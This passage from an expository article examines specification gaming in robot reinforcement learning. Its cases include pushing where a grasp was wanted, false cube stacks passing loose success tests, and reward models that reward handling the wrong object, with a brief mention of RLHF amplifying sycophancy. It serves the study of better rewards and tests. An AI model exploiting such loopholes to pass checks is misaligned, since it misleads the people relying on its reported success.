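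The slide may have been a clumsy grasp that happened to work. In other attempts, the same policy missed the object at first or gripped it by the rim because the gripper was misaligned. One example isn't enough to tell whether the policy had learned to slide objects instead of grasping them.

It fits the definition of specification gaming better than pushcut does in one respect, though, because Giammarino and colleagues wrote that the robot "must grasp an object and move it", but their test did not check for the grasp. Plappert and colleagues described the Fetch pick-and-place task in much the same way, so pushing the block to a target on the table also violates that description. By contrast, Li and colleagues described the aim of the can task as transporting the can to a place next to the pot, which a push does.

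### An efficient solution or a missing requirement

Li and colleagues welcomed pushcut as a discovery and compared it to the "Aha Moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new reasoning habits during reinforcement learning. Given how they stated the task, "discovery" is a better description than "specification gaming", because the can ended up where they wanted it and they gave no reason to care how it got there. Their claim that pushcut is more efficient is less well supported, because they didn't compare the time, distance or force the two methods required.

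The opposing argument starts from the demonstrations, although a thousand examples of grasping could mean either that the designer wanted a grasp or only that a grasp was the easiest method to script. Grasping also avoids side effects that the reward doesn't cover. A carried can doesn't scrape the table or knock over objects in its path, so a designer who always saw the arm carry the can had no reason to include those conditions in the reward.

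Some changes to the task would help to show whether anything important has been lost.

To test whether the model can still grasp, the designer could put the pot on a platform 10 centimetres high and ask for the can beside it, where a push along the table can't deliver it. The fair comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, on the same raised targets. If its success rate has fallen, training has replaced grasping with pushing. If the model lifts the can onto the platform but pushes it on the flat table, it has learned to use the easier method where that works.

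RoboTwin 2.0 already puts clutter in its scenes, so the model learned to push despite some obstacles. A stricter test would put a bar between the can and the pot, low enough for a carried can to clear easily. The test would also need to record whether the bar moves, since a model could push the bar and the can together and still pass a check of the can's position.

**Fragile or unstable objects.** A push can tip an object over. For a slow push on an object of width w, with friction coefficient μ between the object and the table, tipping begins when the point of contact is higher than

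w / (2μ)

A drinks can is about 6.6 centimetres wide and 12 centimetres tall. If μ is 0.3, it tips only when the gripper pushes it more than 11 centimetres above the table. If μ is 0.5, the limit drops to 6.6 centimetres. A policy that pushes at a height of 8 centimetres could therefore succeed every time in a simulator with a slippery table and knock the can over on a real one. *SIMPACT* (2025) describes a system that avoids this error by simulating a push before making it. When the simulation showed that pushing a carton near the top would topple it, the system chose a more stable point.

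Robots that learn to push can also have trouble stopping. In *A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026), a mobile robot learned to push boxes and cylinders to a goal, but often kept pushing after the objects arrived, which moved them away again. The researchers added a training stage to teach it to stop. They counted an episode as a success only if the object was upright and within the permitted distance at the end of 30 seconds. Li and colleagues instead ended an attempt when the simulator marked the task complete. Unless the simulator also checked that the can was at rest, the model could succeed without learning when to stop.

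For fragile objects, the designer can set the same limit on contact force or sideways acceleration for grasping and pushing. A grasp can crush a paper cup that a gentle push would leave intact, so this test won't always favour the grasp.

The instruction "move the can next to the pot" permits a push, but "pick up the can and place it next to the pot" does not. The designer could give the model both instructions in otherwise identical scenes. If the model pushes in response to the first and grasps in response to the second, it has learned an additional method and still follows instructions. If it pushes in both cases, it is ignoring an explicit request, even if pushing is more efficient.

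The success-only reward makes the second outcome a real possibility. The model receives the reward whenever the can arrives, whatever method the instruction specifies, so reinforcement learning gives the model no incentive to treat the two sentences differently. If some training instructions ask for the can to be picked up, pushing it instead still earns the full reward, which could teach the model to disregard that part of the sentence.

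### Paying for the grasp

A designer who wants a grasp can reward it separately. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which trains vision-language-action models with simulated and real data, uses a sparse reward for a pick-and-place task that gives 0.2 for grasping the object and 1 for placing it successfully. A push that passed the placement test would therefore earn 1, compared with 1.2 for a grasp and placement.

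The extra 0.2 encourages grasping but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the arm manages to grasp the object in 70% of attempts and goes on to place it in 60%. The expected reward is

0.2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.74

A push that works 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8, so training would still tend to favour pushing. The arm could also grip the object briefly, collect the 0.2, let go and push it the rest of the way.

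Discounting weakens the bonus further. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0.1 for grasping the target object and 0.1 for holding it over several steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the arm receives each bonus once, at about step 20, and places the object at step 60, the discounted total is about 0.71. A push that finished at step 30 would earn 0.74 without either bonus. However, the object in this task has to end up on a plate, and the rim obstructs pushing.

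Requiring a lift is stricter than giving a bonus for one. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has separate tasks for picking and pushing the same red block. The picking task requires the arm to raise the block at least 17 centimetres, so no push along the table can complete it. This works when the task ends with the lift, but if the object also has to go somewhere, the arm could lift it, put it back down and push it to the target.

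To prevent a robot from pushing an object to its target instead of grasping it, the success criterion has to cover how the object moves as well as where it ends up. The program could require both fingers to touch the object, and the object's lowest point to stay above the table, for most of the distance it travels. This would rule out pushing, but if the limit were too strict, it would also reject a harmless final nudge. The designer should impose it only when the grasp itself matters, for example when the robot will later have to lift the same object out of a box.

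## 2018 to 2026: what counts as a finished stack

To stack one cube on another, a robot has to get it off the table, so pushing it along the surface isn't enough. But the robot can pass a stacking test without leaving a stack, for example by holding the cube in place and never letting go. Popov and colleagues checked only whether the upper brick's centre was inside a box around its target position. Later tests also had conditions on contact, release, stillness and time. Each condition excludes some false stacks but makes the reward harder for an untrained arm to reach.

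Four sets of tasks show how much the tests differ. Gallouédec and colleagues included a stacking task in panda-gym. NVIDIA wrote one for its simulator Isaac Gym, and Rofunc, a robot-learning library, contains a copy of the code. ManiSkill, another library of simulated tasks, has its current test in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RGB-stacking benchmark, in which an arm must put a red object on a blue one while a green object gets in the way. The work used both a simulator and real robots.

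| Test | Height of the upper object's centre | Sideways offset | Contact with the lower object | Release | Stillness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda-gym | Each cube within 5 cm of its target | Included in the 5 cm | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Isaac Gym | Within 2 cm of the proper height | Under 2 cm | Not tested | Gripper over 4 cm from the cube's centre | Not tested |
| ManiSkill | Within 0.5 cm of the proper height | Up to 3.3 cm | Not tested | No grasp | Required |
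| RGB-stacking, simulated | At least 2 cm above the lower centre | Up to 5 cm | Required | No contact with robot or basket | Not tested |
| RGB-stacking, real | Over 2.5 cm above the lower centre | Under 3 cm | Not tested | Fingers open | Not tested |

This section compares the conditions using two 4-centimetre cubes. The green cube is on the table, with its centre 2 centimetres up, and the red cube belongs directly on top of it, with its centre 6 centimetres up. Most of the false stacks below are possibilities inferred from the wording of the tests, not from reports of trained robots. The two documented cases are labelled as documented.

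### Height and alignment

A test that requires the red cube's centre to be about 6 centimetres above the table rejects two cubes lying side by side, but it accepts a red cube the arm holds at that height anywhere in the room. Adding a limit on the sideways offset between the cubes rules this out, but the test still accepts a red cube the arm holds just above the green one.

The limits also have to suit the size of the cubes. In panda-gym, each cube has to be within 5 centimetres of its own target. Suppose the cubes are 4 centimetres wide and lie side by side, one centred 2 centimetres to the left of the target spot and the other 2 centimetres to the right. The lower cube is then 2 centimetres from its target. The cube that belongs on top is 2 centimetres to the side and 4 centimetres too low, so its distance is

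√(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 cm

Both cubes pass, although neither is on top of the other. This loophole is hypothetical. In tests by Gallouédec and colleagues, the success rate was still close to zero after 1.6 million steps, so their policies had learned neither to exploit the loophole nor to stack the cubes.

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) also used a tolerance of 5 centimetres, but with 5-centimetre blocks. A block lying on the table is therefore 5 centimetres below a target in the second layer and always fails the check.

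According to ManiSkill's task description, the red cube must be on the green one "to within half of the cube size", which is 2 centimetres. The code allows an offset of about 3.3 centimetres, which is the distance from the centre of a face to its corner (about 2.8 centimetres) plus half a centimetre. If the cubes' sides line up, the red cube balances only while its centre is less than 2 centimetres from the green cube's centre along either side. A red cube that sticks out by 3 centimetres would therefore pass the position test but topple if the arm let go, so the task's other conditions must reject it.

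### Contact

Requiring the cubes to touch rules out cases where the arm holds the red cube a few millimetres above the green one. This requirement matters more when the objects vary in shape. Lee and colleagues called a stack "surprisingly difficult to define" for their benchmark, which has well over a hundred objects. One red object is 15 centimetres long and can lie flat or stand on end, so no single height is correct.

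In the simulator, Lee and colleagues could read the contacts directly, so they could accept a sideways offset of up to 5 centimetres and did not need to check the fingers. On the real robots, they had only camera estimates of the objects' positions, so they set a tighter limit on the offset and required an open gripper.

*Learning from Guided Play* (2023) counts a stack as finished only when the blue block touches the green one and touches neither the tray nor the gripper. The gripper condition rules out blocks that the gripper is pressing together, and the tray condition rules out blocks lying side by side.

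### Release

**The arm doesn't let go of the cube.** In September 2022, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum posted *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions*, which describes policies the user had trained on the Isaac Gym task. The user thought the Franka arm's stacking looked good, "assuming the Franka does not need to let go of the cube". The post includes a video and reward curves from two training runs, but no count of how often the arm let go.

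The reward in Rofunc's copy of the code would explain the behaviour. While the arm holds the cube up, it collects rewards for lifting and alignment at every step. The first step that earns the stacking reward also ends the episode, so the arm receives that reward only once. If holding the cube earns H per step and stacking earns S, holding on for the remaining n steps is worth more whenever

nH > S

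With H = 3 and S = 16, for example, six more steps of holding are enough. The user's reward curves peaked around 800, which would fit an arm that collects the holding reward for most of a long episode. The user concluded that the code was working and that the reward function might have changed.

If the user's version had the same reward, the release condition correctly withheld the stacking reward from an arm that was still holding the cube, and the fault was in the reward amounts. Letting go would be worthwhile if the episode continued and the arm received a larger reward for every step that the stack stood.

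Other designers have treated release differently. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019), which covers stacks of two to four blocks, adds 1 to the reward when the gripper moves away from the finished stack. But success depends only on the blocks' positions, so an arm that never releases the last block can still count as successful. *SkillS* (2022) gives no stacking reward until the gripper has let go and moved away. *Abstract-to-Executable Trajectory Translation for One-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) requires the arm to return to its starting position.

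A ban on grasping can still allow a stack in which the robot is propping up a cube. One fingertip could stop the red cube, which sticks out by 3 centimetres, from toppling by pressing down on its supported edge with a force at least equal to the cube's weight. This would pass if the program recognises a grasp only when both fingers squeeze the cube. It would fail if the rules banned any contact with the robot or required the gripper to move several centimetres away.

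### Stillness and duration

An arm can also let go of a cube before the cube has settled. Isaac Gym's test allows the cube to be up to 2 centimetres too high, so a cube dropped from above could earn the stacking reward in mid-air. The episode would end before it was clear whether the cube would bounce off.

ManiSkill requires the red cube to move at no more than 1 centimetre per second and rotate at no more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second. If the arm lets go of the red cube when it sticks out 3 centimetres past the green cube's edge, the red cube starts to tip over that edge. If it doesn't slip, it exceeds both limits within about 4 milliseconds. A program that checks the scene 20 times a second would usually detect this motion.

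According to a comment in the code, simulation on graphics processors can give a high rotation speed for a cube that is not really rotating. This suggests that ManiSkill's developers chose the spin limit to allow for simulator noise, not in response to an exploit.

A cube can be still at one step and fall at the next, perhaps because the departing gripper brushes against it. To exclude cases in which the red object is briefly above the blue one and then falls off, Lee and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the stack is standing at the end of the 20-second episode. Of the conditions in these suites, this one is most clearly linked to a particular false success, although they don't report how often it happened.

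Checking only the last step leaves a smaller loophole, because an object could arrive just as time runs out and fall right after. Requiring the stack to stand for the whole last second (20 steps at the robot's control rate) would close most of that loophole.

Some training guides are less strict. RLinf's *RL with IsaacLab* tells users to monitor the "success_once" measure while they train a model to stack three blocks. The name suggests that passing the test at any one step is enough. By contrast, *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) keeps the episode running after the arm has stacked three cubes, which leaves time for the policy to knock them over.

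### Which cube is on top

When the task is to stack a red cube on a green one, the test also has to reject green on red. ManiSkill does this by subtracting the green cube's height from the red cube's. The correct stack gives +4 centimetres and the reversed one gives −4, so the reversed stack fails. A test that used only the size of the difference would accept both.

Lee and colleagues printed the formula for the stacking stage of their training reward with the wrong sign. As printed, it rewards the arm only when the red object is at least 3 centimetres below the blue one. The text beside it gives the correct rule and their policies did learn to stack, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula.

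Some tasks don't need this condition. *Stack Two Cubes*, a documentation page for another simulated task, describes the goal as a vertical stack without specifying which cube goes on top, so either order is a real success.

Even a test that names both cubes can pass a stack that a third object helps support. In RGB-stacking, the red object could rest partly on the blue object and partly on the green obstacle. It would then touch the blue object but not the robot or the basket, and it would pass if it was high enough and close enough to the blue object's centre. This would be a false success only if the designer wanted the blue object to carry all the weight.

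### The price of a strict test

Each extra condition makes success by chance less likely. Suppose random movements bring the red cube to the right place in one episode in 1,000. If the arm lets go in a tenth of those episodes, and the cube stays up after a fifth of those releases, the arm earns a reward under the full test in one episode in 50,000.

An untrained arm can fail to learn stacking even when the test checks only the blocks' positions. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, hindsight experience replay with a sparse reward never learned to stack two blocks. Adding demonstrations raised the success rate to 99% for two or three blocks, but to only 1% for four. A separate reward for each correctly placed block then raised the four-block rate to 91%.

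Rewards for partial progress bring back the problem of the arm that refuses to stack, which Popov and colleagues met in 2017. Let H be the reward per step for holding the cube in place, S the reward for a finished stack, and F the reward after the cube has fallen off. If the arm can't recover from a fall, letting go is worthwhile only when its probability of success, p, satisfies

p > (H − F) / (S − F)

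The following figures are undiscounted and use the best case for each reward. They assume that the cube falls next to the other one, with the gripper close by, and that robosuite doesn't count the cube as stacked while the arm still holds it.

| Training reward | Holding the cube in place | Finished stack | Cube fallen beside the other | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robosuite | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 71% |
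| ManiSkill | 6.75 | 8 | 2 | 79% |
| RGB-stacking | 0.8 | 1 | 0.54 | 57% |

The problem can be overcome. Lee and colleagues used the RGB-stacking reward to train policies that succeeded in 79.3% of simulated tests on five difficult sets of objects. People who controlled the arm with game pads succeeded 46.6% of the time.

The 0.54 in the last row comes from a separate possible loophole. The hovering stage of the RGB-stacking reward, as printed, depends only on how close the red object is to a point 4 centimetres above the blue one, so the arm doesn't have to lift anything. When the two cubes touch side by side on the table, the red cube's centre is about 5.7 centimetres from that point, and the arm receives 0.54 per step. The lifting stage gives at most 0.4, so pushing the red cube against the blue one can earn more than lifting it somewhere else.

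Changing the size of the cubes can also introduce a fault. In Rofunc's copy of the Isaac Gym task, the arm puts a 5-centimetre cube on a 7-centimetre one. The arm earns the lifting reward only when the upper cube's centre is more than 9 centimetres above the table, and in a finished stack it is at 9.5 centimetres. With two 4-centimetre cubes, the same formula would set the threshold at 8 centimetres, but the upper cube's centre would be at only 6 centimetres in a finished stack. This would recreate the gap in rewards that led the 2017 arm to hold on to its brick.

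Designers can avoid some of these problems by making a sparse reward easier to reach. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gradually increased the number of cubes and broke difficult tasks into easier ones. Its policy stacked six cubes in 95.5% of attempts, while a version that didn't break up the tasks never succeeded. RLinf starts from a model already trained by imitation, so some early attempts may succeed.

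*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* relied on 3,000 recorded episodes from a scripted controller. If the controller displaced a lower cube while stacking, it put that cube back before continuing. The researchers found these corrections crucial for learning to stack three cubes.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues used a shaped reward for training and a separate, strict test to measure success. A fault in the shaped reward can therefore produce a worse policy, but only a fault in the success test can inflate the reported success rate.

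*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examines such tests and uses the term "phantom success" for an attempt that passes without satisfying the instruction. In one example, the robot is supposed to shake a bottle, but it passes by lifting the bottle 3 centimetres. RoboTwin 2.0, the benchmark from the can-and-pot case, keeps a test scenario only if a scripted expert passes it. This shows that the test accepts a correct attempt, but not that it rejects an incorrect one. To check a stacking test for phantom successes, a designer could also script failures, such as holding the cube in place, dropping it from above, letting it fall after one step, or stacking the cubes in the wrong order.

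## 2026: visual reward models that pay for handling the wrong object

In 2026, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, using rewards from a visual reward model. In one arrangement of the scene, the arm learned to stack a different cube. These wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, as the team had predicted before training. In a second task, the arm got better at opening the requested drawer but also opened the wrong one more often, and the same thing happened on a physical arm.

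### Scoring an attempt from images and a sentence

Researchers who train real robots by reinforcement learning have usually had to label every attempt by hand or write a reward formula and tune it by trial and error. *RoboReward* presents visual reward models as a way to avoid both, since one model can score attempts across many tasks and robots.

The RoboReward models score a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. The team trained two versions, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,000 scored episodes. Most public recordings of robots show successes, so the team created failure examples by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions the robot hadn't followed.

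*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rival model trained on more than a million recordings. The model estimates the probability of success and the progress at each frame. It also learns to pick the better of two recordings, so it can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some pairs include a recording of a different task, for which the correct progress is zero.

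Liang and colleagues compared the two models on a real arm that had to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The reward model supplied the reward and signaled when an attempt had succeeded. In 20 test trials each, training raised the success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to RoboReward often giving top scores for moving the wrong object. During training, 45 of its 51 success signals were false, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. A false signal also ended the attempt, so the arm received the reward without going on to the bowl.

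Luo and colleagues later found the same fault in Robometer. Their tasks were harder to judge because the right and wrong objects differed only in position or colour.

### Two cubes and three placements

In the stacking task, there was also a decoy cube on the table, either blue or a shade of red close to the target's. The robot was instructed to stack the bright red cube, so stacking the decoy was a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

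The policy was a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. As a result, it chose a cube mostly by its position, so when the team swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one.

Luo and colleagues kept Robometer frozen, so training changed only the policy. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt. The team used the simulator state to determine the real outcome, and counted a cube as stacked only if it was within 6 millimetres of its target position horizontally, nearly level, touching the block and free of the gripper for the last three control steps. The decoy had to pass the same test, so the wrong-object stacks were real stacks.

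Before training, the team scored the initial policy's attempts. With the near-red decoy, the average scores were:

| Cube on the block | Taken from position 1 | Taken from position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Robometer gave slightly higher scores to the correct cube, but the cube's starting position mattered much more. If the target is in position 1, the decoy is in position 2, and stacking the decoy earns more. Swapping the cubes reverses this. The team therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only in the first of these three placements:

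| Target | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Near-red, position 2 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Position 2 | Near-red, position 1 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Position 1 | Near-red or blue, position 2 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last placement, some training episodes had a near-red decoy and others a blue one. Stacking the blue cube from position 2 scored only 0.17 on average. Weighted by how often the initial policy stacked each decoy, wrong-object stacks from position 2 averaged about 0.45, while correct stacks averaged 0.67. The policy had the same position preference with both decoys, so it learned from the low scores for blue cubes to avoid the near-red ones too.

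Each result comes from three training runs of 5,040 attempts. The success rate rose to 88% and 84% in the last two placements. In the first placement, the team also trained the policy on the simulator's own success test, which removed the wrong-object stacks. This means Robometer's scoring caused them, not the task or the training method.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the drawer task, the arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt was a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres further and failed to open the middle one. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. Training changed these rates by the following numbers of percentage points:

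| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| How far the middle drawer opened, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes became more frequent in all five runs that used Robometer's success probability. The published recipe combines Robometer's progress estimates with a penalty for each step, and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of the wrong-object failures passed that threshold, but only 73% of the successes did.

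The team then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The difference between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly certain that the Robometer group failed this way more often, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

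Using real images didn't make Robometer's scores more accurate either. On videos of the initial policy's real trials, it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes 0.34, though these averages cover just 10 failures and 13 successes.

### When an outcome becomes more common

The team's predictions come from a standard result about training with a penalty for leaving the initial policy. Training of this kind maximises

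average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the initial policy, π is the trained policy, and KL measures how different their behaviour is. A larger β means a heavier penalty. The best policy under this formula produces each attempt τ, which has reward r(τ), with probability

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its reward. If the penalty is heavy, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Let p₀(c) be the initial frequency of an outcome c, r̄(c) its mean reward, and r̄ the mean reward of all attempts. The new frequency is then approximately

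p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × (1 + r̄(c)/β) / (1 + r̄/β)

The outcome becomes more common when r̄(c) exceeds r̄. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same comparison to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more sycophantic.

Luo and colleagues added that the average should cover only the attempts that an outcome can replace. In the stacking task, the policy chose between two positions, so wrong-object stacks could replace correct ones. In the first placement, wrong-object stacks had a mean score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more wrong-object stacks.

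The exponential formula shows how quickly such a gap can grow. If every stack earned its group's mean score, training would multiply the ratio of wrong to correct stacks by

exp((0.67 − 0.55)/β)

With β = 0.1, this factor is about 3.3. The initial policy made 26 wrong and 24 correct stacks in 128 attempts, so the ratio of wrong to correct stacks would rise from about 1.1 to 3.6. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks score 0.52 and correct ones 0.73, so by the same formula the ratio would fall to about an eighth of its initial value.

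In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, and most attempts achieve very little. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32, so the rule predicts that both will increase. The figures imply an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. Applying the exponential formula to these averages, with β = 0.5 as an illustration, gives shares close to the measured ones:

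| Outcome | Mean score | Share before training | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

The close match depends partly on the choice of β. The formula is also only an approximation, because it reweights behaviour the policy already has, while real training can create new behaviour. The team tested the formula more strictly with policies that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Across 26 cases, each a drawer or stacking run tested with one decoy colour, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

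The hardest part of applying the rule to any task is working out which attempts the policy is choosing between. If the team had compared wrong-object stacks with all attempts, as it did for the drawers, the rule would have wrongly predicted an increase in all three stacking placements. The team had good grounds for the narrower comparison, since it had measured how the initial policy chose its cube, and it fixed the predictions before training.

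### How accuracy and rising success hide the fault

Before using a reward model, researchers commonly check that it scores successes higher than failures. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC looked good on the initial drawer policy's attempts, at 0.85.

That figure combines two very different results. Robometer scored 0.914 when it had to tell successes from ordinary failures, such as attempts that opened nothing, but only 0.539 when it had to tell them from wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so the combined figure is

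0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In a second drawer study, which used a different initial policy, Robometer did rank wrong-object failures above successes more often than not, but its overall AUROC was 0.813.

The usual check during training is whether the success rate rises. It rose in the drawer task, even though training was turning ordinary failures into wrong-object failures as well as successes. In the second drawer study, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Over five runs, 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

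The more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which reward rises but success does not, is easier to notice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task in which the predicted reward rose throughout training but the policy never succeeded. Luo and colleagues also made success fall by training harder on the highest scores. In one run with the 24 noise sequences, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

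These findings qualify a claim in *RoboReward*, which reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on stored attempts and the success of policies trained with it. Both results can be true, because a more accurate model may produce more successes on average even if its average error is a poor guide to which failures will become more common. In the drawer runs with 24 noise sequences, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the initial AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, but 0.80 with the gap between the wrong-object failures' mean score and the overall mean.

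### A task without an object

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored drawer attempts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so they depended on the kind of task requested. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin, 4.91 to 4.83 on its five-point scale.

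In 2017, people misjudged the hand hovering in front of an object because the camera could not show depth. The images in the 2026 work contain the necessary information, and Luo and colleagues note that a person could label wrong-object failures by watching the videos. They recommend training reward models on more examples of the right action applied to the wrong object in the same scene.

Fixing this may take more than adding a few relabelled videos. RoboReward's training data already included videos paired with nearly correct instructions, and the model still gave both drawers almost the same score. Robometer's training pairs came from different tasks across its whole collection, so the model could often have distinguished them by the kind of action alone. *DenseReward* (2026) generates artificial failures to train a reward model, but they are limited to collisions, missed grasps, dropped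 objects and jerky movement, and don't include a flawless grasp of the wrong object.

Consistent scores don't guarantee that a model understood the instruction either. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions without changing their meaning and checked whether a model's verdict on the same video flipped between failure and success. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, the verdict flipped on 30% of the videos for GPT-5.1 and 11% for the larger RoboReward model. Jeung and colleagues reasonably count this greater stability as an advantage of dedicated reward models, but a model that ignored the object's name would also give stable scores when that name was reworded.

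### Putting the other objects back

The repair that Luo and colleagues propose removes the wrong object's movement from the pictures before the reward model sees them:

1. The arm completes an attempt, and the program stores the simulator state at each of the eight frames that Robometer will judge.
2. In a copy of each state, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position.
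3. It renders the eight frames again and gives them to Robometer with the original instruction.

If the arm stacked the decoy, the new frames show the decoy back on the table and nothing on the block. The mean score for wrong-object stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while correct stacks still averaged 0.55. Three training runs with this reward produced no wrong-object stacks in their final tests, and the success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

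On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the real arm, the policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

The team checked that moving the objects back made the difference. When the program rendered the frames again without moving anything, the stacking policies still ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts. The team also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. This failed on the drawer task because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with that rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

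The re-rendered reward gives no credit for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalise it either, so an arm that opens both drawers can still earn the full reward. It also requires a simulator and a correct list of the objects that the instruction names. A team that trains directly on a real robot can't put the objects back in place in its recordings.

The check before training is easier to use elsewhere. It requires one set of attempts by the initial policy, each labelled and scored. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

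### Limits and similar findings

The main experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the hardware trials cover only the drawers. The initial policies also had wrong-object failures fairly often. In the stacking task this was by design, since half the demonstrations showed the decoy. A policy that almost never touched the wrong object would give training much less to amplify. Even with the initial policies the team chose, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of 20 training runs in the experiments with 24 noise sequences.

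Policies trained on ordinary data make such mistakes too. *InstructMove* (2026) tested a general-purpose robot model, π₀.₅, in scenes with several similar objects. In most of its failures, the model successfully lifted the wrong object, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of a yellow lemon. In 15 of 18 failures, the object it lifted shared an obvious feature with the target.

The study by Luo and colleagues seems to have no published reply yet, but other work also finds that visual reward models overrate failed attempts. In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared one successful and one failed attempt to fold a cloth by counting how often each model's estimate of progress reached a new high. By this measure, the failed attempt earned 88% as much reward as the successful one with Robometer, and 50% as much with their own model. Their model compares short clips of the attempt with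 a single successful demonstration and gives a reward only when it finds a confident match further along in the demonstration. Without the confidence requirement, the failed attempt earned almost twice as much reward as the successful one.

Yang and colleagues didn't test wrong-object failures. Their confidence requirement might reject an attempt that moves an object of a different shape or colour from the one in the demonstration. Substituting a near-red cube for a bright red one would be a harder test, because the movement and most of the picture would match the demonstration.

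## Are these cases mere bugs or evidence about capable agents?

Some researchers treat the flipped brick and similar cases as coding errors in narrow systems, which a designer notices by watching the robot and fixes in a line or two of code. Others argue that finding a loophole takes the same ability as finding a good solution, so better agents will need better specifications. A third possible view is that the cases expose faults in specifications but reveal little about the agents. The evidence partly supports each view. Stronger agents exploit some faulty rewards more than weaker agents do, but not all of them, and some repairs work while others replace one fault with another.

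### How lab stories became evidence

In a February 2018 essay, Irpan collected several of these stories to explain why deep reinforcement learning so often failed. Irpan recalled being annoyed by OpenAI's earlier post about the boat that circled instead of racing, because its lesson seemed "blindingly obvious". While writing the essay, Irpan realised that the post still had the most compelling video of a faulty reward, and conceded that it had been useful.

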